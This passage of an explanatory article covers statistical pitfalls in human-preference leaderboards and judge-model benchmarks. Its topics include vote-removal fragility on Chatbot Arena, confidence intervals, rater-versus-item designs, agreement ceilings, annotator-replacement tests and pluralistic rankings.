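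Removing two votes was enough to change the leader mainly because the two versions of GPT-4 were almost tied. Huang and colleagues had to remove 38 votes to change the leader after leaving out every comparison involving the second-placed model, and 63 after leaving out those involving the second- to fifth-placed models. Professional basketball has the same problem, as removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team.

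Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it uses expert raters and carefully written questions. The questions may have helped, but the expert raters can't be the whole explanation, because the version with a judge model was also far more robust than Chatbot Arena. Another possible reason is that MT-Bench compared only six models of widely differing ability.

The percentages in the table are also hard to compare because the share of votes needed to erase a lead of the same statistical strength falls as the number of votes grows. Suppose two models meet in n votes and the leader is ahead by two standard errors, which researchers would usually call a clear lead. The leader then has about 2√n more wins than losses, so removing 2√n of its wins creates a tie. That is 100 votes (4%) if n is 2,500, and 1,000 votes (0.4%) if n is 250,000.

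*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that Bradley–Terry scores predict the wrong odds when Chatbot Arena compares closely related models. Correcting for this barely changed the ranking, because most votes compare unrelated models. The study didn't test the effect of removing influential votes.

### What a published margin of error covers

Leaderboards usually publish a 95% confidence interval around each score, but this interval accounts for only some of the ways a ranking can be wrong.

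| Reason the order could change | Does the usual interval cover it? | Do more votes help? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few votes | Yes, if the votes are independent | Yes |
| A different rater pool | No | Not if they come from the same pool |
| A few influential votes | Only in part | They raise the number of votes needed to reverse a real lead, but not the share |

**Too few votes.** An interval shows how much a score would typically vary if the site collected the same number of votes again from the same kinds of people. For two evenly matched models that face only each other, *CoArena* (2026), a proposal for a live leaderboard of AI agents, puts the margin of error on their score difference at about 681/√n Elo points after n votes. That is 68 points after 100 votes and 22 after 1,000.

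On November 22, 2026, the main text leaderboard of Arena (2026), as Chatbot Arena is now called, had 427 models and 9.2 million votes. Gemini 4 Carbon led by 7 points. By the formula, the top two models would need about 9,500 direct votes to bring the margin of error down to 7 points. (Votes against other models also help, so the real number could differ.)

In November 2025, LMArena, the company that runs the site, began showing the range of ranks each model could hold given all the models' confidence intervals. It had previously shown only the best rank in that range, which favored new models with few votes. At the time of the change, four models could have ranked first. LMArena said user suggestions had led to the change and didn't mention the work by Huang and colleagues.

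The usual way of calculating intervals treats votes as independent, but one person may cast many votes and favour the same style every time. Suppose 100 people each cast ten votes on the same two models, and any two votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.2. By the formula for panels of judges, the 1,000 votes carry as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 357, independent votes, so the interval should be 1.7 times as wide. *CoArena* therefore groups votes by rater when calculating intervals. It would publish no interval if only three people had cast all 211 votes in its example.

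Grouping votes by rater still relies on future raters resembling the present ones, so it can't show what experts would have chosen in place of website visitors. Each Arena model has appeared in about 43,000 votes on average. If those votes were independent, a typical win rate would have a standard error of about 0.24 points. Switching from experts to crowdworkers on MultiPref moved win rates by 1.9 points, about eight times that standard error.

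Nobody knows whether changing Arena's voters would have an effect of that size. If it did, the order of the top ten would be quite uncertain. First and tenth place are only 26 Elo points apart, so the first model should beat the tenth about 54% of the time. With an effect of that size, models in adjacent places would have about a 44% chance of swapping, and the first and tenth about an 8% chance.

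Intervals reflect random variation in the votes, whereas Huang and colleagues removed the most influential votes. They also tried removing a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, and the top model stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On every other leaderboard they tested, it stayed the same in all 100.

A lead that two votes can overturn is almost certainly within the margin of error, so a reader who checks the intervals would already know not to trust it. Ranks based on intervals are harder to change, but on Chatbot Arena, removing 29 votes still changed which models shared first place. On Webdev Arena, one model led alone even after allowing for the intervals, but removing 160 of the 10,501 votes ended its sole lead.

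## Benchmark designs that take account of disagreement

A team collecting 1,000 preference labels could have one person label 1,000 items, ten people label the same 100 items, or 1,000 people label one item each. These designs differ in how much the result depends on which raters were chosen.

### More items or more raters?

Suppose raters score a model's answers from 0 to 100. The model's mean score depends partly on which items the benchmark includes, because some suit the model better than others, and partly on the raters, because some like its style more than others do. Each label also varies for reasons specific to that rater, answer and occasion. If the raters share the work evenly, then

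variance of the mean score = item²/N + rater²/M + rest²/L

where N is the number of items, M the number of raters and L the number of labels. The terms on top are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the three kinds of variation. The table uses 20 points for items, 5 for raters and 20 for the rest.

| Design | Labels | Item part | Rater part | Rest | Typical error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
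| One rater, 100 items | 100 | 4 | 25 | 4 | 5.7 points |
| One rater, 1,000 items | 1,000 | 0.4 | 25 | 0.4 | 5.1 points |
| One rater, 10,000 items | 10,000 | 0.04 | 25 | 0.04 | 5.0 points |
| Ten raters, the same 100 items | 1,000 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.6 points |
| Ten raters, 100 different items each | 1,000 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 raters, one item each | 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.4 | 0.9 points |

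With one rater, a hundred times as many items reduces the error only from 5.7 points to 5.0. It can never fall below 5, because the same person's taste affects every label. (A rater who is equally harsh on every model does no harm to a ranking. The harm comes from liking one model's style more than other people do.)

For a ranking with a fixed number of labels, it is usually best to use many raters and collect one label per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found this in machine translation, where rankings were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings on half as many documents. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested ways to predict how a panel would label emotions. In all 15 budget settings, spreading the labels across items worked better than concentrating them on fewer items, and a second extra label on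 the same item helped much less than the first.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that more raters per item often help more than more items. They used real human labels to simulate models that label items themselves, as judge models do. Model A's labels followed the same distribution as people's, and model B's followed that distribution with 30% noise mixed in. They looked for the smallest number of human labels that would show A to be better at the usual significance level.

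| Human labels | Compared with the majority vote | Compared with the full spread of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 labels, 1 per item | 1,000 labels, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 labels, 1 per item | 500 labels, 80 per item |
| Offensive text | 2,500 labels, 2 per item | 1,000 labels, 140 per item |

The best design therefore depended on the measure. Each simulated model gave as many labels per item as people did, so adding labels also made model B's majority vote more accurate and the gap harder to detect. Measures that use the full spread of labels need many raters because a few labels can't show how divided people are. In their summary of the work, *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend more items for measuring majority votes and often more than ten raters per item for measuring the range of opinion.

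The designs in the last column would be risky in practice. A budget of 1,000 labels with 120 per item covers only about eight items. That was enough in the simulation because model B had the same share of noise on every item. A real model may be good at essays and bad at tax questions, and eight items could easily be too few to show this.

*Forest vs Tree* also treated labels on different items as unrelated, ignoring that a rater's taste can affect every item they label. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, corrected this using data that recorded who gave each label. In the toxicity data, the same people had labelled batches of 20 comments. Accounting for this raised the number of labels needed to tell two models apart by majority vote from 500 to 2,500.

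### How many raters a ranking needs

Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, tested how many raters and sentences a reliable ranking needs, using seven systems that read text aloud in Indian languages. More than 1,900 people made over 120,000 comparisons, and the researchers recalculated the ranking from smaller samples. They called a ranking reliable once its Spearman correlation with the full ranking reached 0.95. That took about 200 raters for five systems and about 100 for seven. With 200 raters, it also took about 1,000 different sentences.

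The threshold may partly explain the odd result that seven systems needed fewer raters than five. Swapping two adjacent systems lowers the correlation to 0.90 in a ranking of five but only to 0.96 in a ranking of seven, so a ranking of seven can contain one such swap and still meet the threshold.

These numbers are probably too low for a crowded leaderboard, because the first and last systems in the study were 323 points apart on an Elo-like scale. The smaller samples also came from the same pool of raters as the full ranking, so the study doesn't show how many raters are needed for a ranking to hold in a different pool.

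### Estimating the ceiling from a double-rated subset

One label per item can't show how reliable the labels are, though it may be efficient for ranking models. A cheap remedy is to have a second rater label a random sample of the items without seeing the first labels. Double-rating 200 items in a 1,000-item benchmark adds 20% to the labelling cost.

If each rater is wrong at the same rate on every item, and their errors are independent, the ceiling for a judge follows from how often the two raters agree:

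ceiling = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If two raters agree on 74.5% of items, the estimated ceiling is 85%. With 200 double-rated items, the margin of error puts the ceiling between about 80% and 89%. With only 50, the range is about 75% to 93%, which is too wide to be much use.

The formula can also mislead when some items are harder than others. Suppose raters always agree on 49% of items and choose at random on the other 51%. They would again agree 74.5% of the time, but even the best judge could match only 74.5% of the labels. Two labels per item aren't enough to distinguish this case from the first, so the benchmark's designers should report a ceiling between 74.5% and 85%, or collect more labels on some of the items. The formula also overestimates accuracy when raters make the same errors, as with the logicians, whose agreement made them look 13 points more accurate than they were.

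### Rechecking and discussion

Raters who recheck their labels can correct careless mistakes, whereas collecting a second label only reveals them. Rechecking takes a lot of time when the raters also discuss the items. LMCA's meetings took about nine minutes per critique for each person present.

If two of five raters give in to pressure from the other three, the share of rater pairs that agree rises from 40% to 100%. Higher agreement after a meeting is therefore weak evidence that the labels have improved.

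The simplest protection is to save the first labels and publish them beside the final ones. Anand and colleagues did something similar within a single session by locking each rater's overall choice before asking about qualities such as intelligibility and expressiveness, so raters couldn't change the choice to fit their later answers. Benchmark designers could also give new raters the written arguments without revealing who made them or how many people held each view. If the new raters changed their labels about as often as the people in the meeting did, the changes in the meeting probably came from the arguments rather than social pressure.

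### Scoring a judge against all the labels

If 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, a benchmark that keeps only the majority label gives a judge full marks for choosing A and none for choosing B. The judge gets no extra credit for predicting the split.

A benchmark can instead have the judge estimate the share of raters who prefer A, then score that estimate against the individual votes. The Brier score, a common penalty, is the squared difference between the estimate and each vote, counting a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as 0.

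| Judge's estimate for A | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 |

The correct estimate has the lowest average penalty, even with only one label per item, provided there are enough items. But showing that a judge misread a particular item requires a large panel, because a small panel's split often differs from that of the pool it was drawn from. Five raters drawn from a pool that favours A by 60 to 40 will split three to two for A only 35% of the time, and they will be unanimous about 9% of the time.

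Scoring against the votes also rewards a judge for predicting raters' mistakes. If 5% of raters misclick, a judge scores best by predicting that a clearly better answer will get 95% of the votes, not 100%. The method therefore suits a benchmark of how well models predict people's choices, but it suits a test of correctness less well unless raters have first rechecked their labels or marked every answer they accept.

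### Can a model replace one human rater?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test for deciding when a judge model can replace a human rater. The test leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the model or that rater agrees better with the rest. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

Suppose Ana is the rater left out. Over 100 items, she agrees with the other raters more closely than the model does on 25, the model agrees more closely on 20, and they tie on 55. Ana therefore does at least as well as the model on 80 items, and the model does at least as well as Ana on 75, which puts it five points behind.

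The test lets the model be somewhat worse than a human rater, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 20 points when the raters are experts, 15 for trained raters and 10 for crowdworkers. The model beats Ana if there is enough evidence that it trails her by less than the allowance. Here it would beat her if she were an expert (p = 0.014) but not if she were a crowdworker (p = 0.23). It passes the whole test if it beats at least half the raters, after a correction for multiple comparisons.

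A pass therefore means that the model is good enough for its price, not as good as an expert. The original experiments used models that are now old. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed, but none passed on MT-Bench with a plain prompt. The test can be too easy when nearly every label is the same. On one measure of news summaries, 89% of the majority scores were 5 out of 5, so a model that always answered 5 would have passed. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the rarer labels.

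They also describe a version for benchmarks with a single expert, which checks whether the model or a non-expert matches the expert more closely. This helps a team decide who should label the remaining items, but it assumes the expert's labels are correct.

The original test requires the same raters to label many of the same items, which rarely happens on a public website. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. If the human labels have a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60, the mixed panel's alpha must stay above 0.56, with enough data to rule out chance.

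Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 35% of the model-dataset combinations with the standard prompt and 47% with each model's best prompt. One set of images had known correct labels, so the researchers could check the test itself. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people on these images, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

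This evidence is encouraging for tasks with right answers, but less so for preferences. When people barely agree, replacing one of them with a model changes little, and in simulations a model that answered at random could pass the test when human agreement was below 0.1. The researchers recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2, and most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs were below that.

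A model can also pass overall while matching some groups poorly. On a chatbot safety dataset, four models passed with all raters pooled, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed in the Latinx group. A failure in a small group can come from too little data or from a real mismatch, so it is a reason to collect more labels from that group.

Both tests replace one rater at a time, but benchmarks often use a judge model for every label. Doing so brings the number of raters in the variance formula back to one.

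### Two populations with the same votes

In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) argue that the Bradley–Terry model hides the preferences of large groups of users even without noise. In their example, people rank six models, a to f.

In the first population, 60% of people rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. The second population has ten equal groups, each with a different ranking, such as "a, b, c, f, d, e" or "c, b, d, f, e, a", but all ten groups put f fourth.

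| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Result for every pair of models | The earlier letter wins 60–40 | The earlier letter wins 60–40 |
| People's favourite model | a for 60%, f for 40% | a for 50%, b for 30%, c for 20% |
| People whose favourite is a, b or c | 60% | 100% |

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the number of wins for each pair. Those numbers are identical for the two populations, so the model must give both the same strengths and the same order, from a to f, however many votes are collected. Yet in the second population, everyone who tries the top three models will find their favourite among them, while 40% of the first population will find only the three models they like least.

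Two votes per person are enough to tell the populations apart if the website records which votes came from the same person. In the first population, everyone who chooses f over a also chooses f over b, but in the second, nobody who chooses f over a does.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a remedy from the theory of electing committees. They call a list of the top k models locally stable if no more than 1/k of users prefer any single outside model to every model on the list. For a list of three, the limit is a third. The list a, b, c fails in the first population because 40% prefer f to all three. Replacing c with f solves the problem, since the list then includes a for 60% of users and f for the other 40%. The list a, b, c already passes in the second population.

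The method builds such lists from votes, using several comparisons from each user. It chooses models that represent many users well, sets those users aside, and then chooses models for the remaining users. Longer lists need more comparisons per user.

The mathematical guarantee is loose. For a single list, it limits the share of users dissatisfied with the top k to a little over 16/k, which exceeds 100% for a top ten. The method did much better in simulations. The researchers created artificial users from Chatbot Arena votes, with one cluster of tastes for each of 20 kinds of prompt. When users in a cluster had very similar tastes, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and the top five, while both versions of the new method passed at every length. When tastes within each cluster varied widely, the Bradley–Terry ranking passed too.

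These results show that the problem could occur on a real leaderboard, but not that it does. The simulated users had fixed rankings, whereas a real person may prefer one model for code and another for poetry. The method also has to choose which pairs each user sees, so the researchers couldn't run it on votes the website had already collected.

### The case for one overall ranking

Many buyers want to choose just one model. A company that can pay for only one can't give f to 40% of its staff and a to the rest. If its staff resemble the first population, a is the sensible purchase, because 60% prefer it to any alternative. This is consistent with local stability, which places no restriction on a list of one. Local stability becomes useful when people can try several models.

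Separate rankings for each group are also noisier. A win rate from 10,000 votes has a margin of error of about one percentage point. If the site divides those votes equally among 20 groups, the margin for each group is about 4.4 points, which is more than enough to reorder closely ranked models. Even if all 20 groups had the same preferences, about one would by chance appear to differ significantly from the known overall rate.

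A leaderboard could keep one overall ranking for people who need a default and add a short list of models chosen to cover different tastes. Rankings for particular groups make sense when there are enough votes and the site chose the groups before seeing the results.

### What a benchmark report should state

| What to state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Who the raters were, how many there were and how the team recruited them | To judge whether they resemble the model's intended users |
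| The number of labels per item and per rater | To see whether a few people's tastes dominate |
| Every individual label, with an anonymous code for each rater | To recalculate agreement and margins of error, and to look for groups with different tastes |
| How raters could record a tie, and how the scores treat ties | To compare agreement rates across benchmarks |
| The ceiling, its margin of error and its assumptions | To know how much of a judge's shortfall could come from the labels |
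| The ranking under another rater pool | To see whether the order holds for other users |

Most of this takes little effort. Anand and colleagues, for example, published their raters' ages, which show that only 114 of the 1,915 raters were in the oldest group, 40 to 65. The ranking could be quite different for older listeners. Anonymous rater codes are also easy to include, but Pandita and colleagues point out that public datasets often omit them. Without these codes, nobody can measure how consistent one person's taste is across items.

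Testing a second pool is the expensive part, but it doesn't require relabelling every comparison. Suppose two pools choose opposite winners on about 9% of comparisons, as experts and crowdworkers did on the clearer MultiPref pairs. Relabelling 1,000 comparisons per model would measure the shift in each model's win rate to within about two percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a five-point shift, but not to determine the order of models one point apart.
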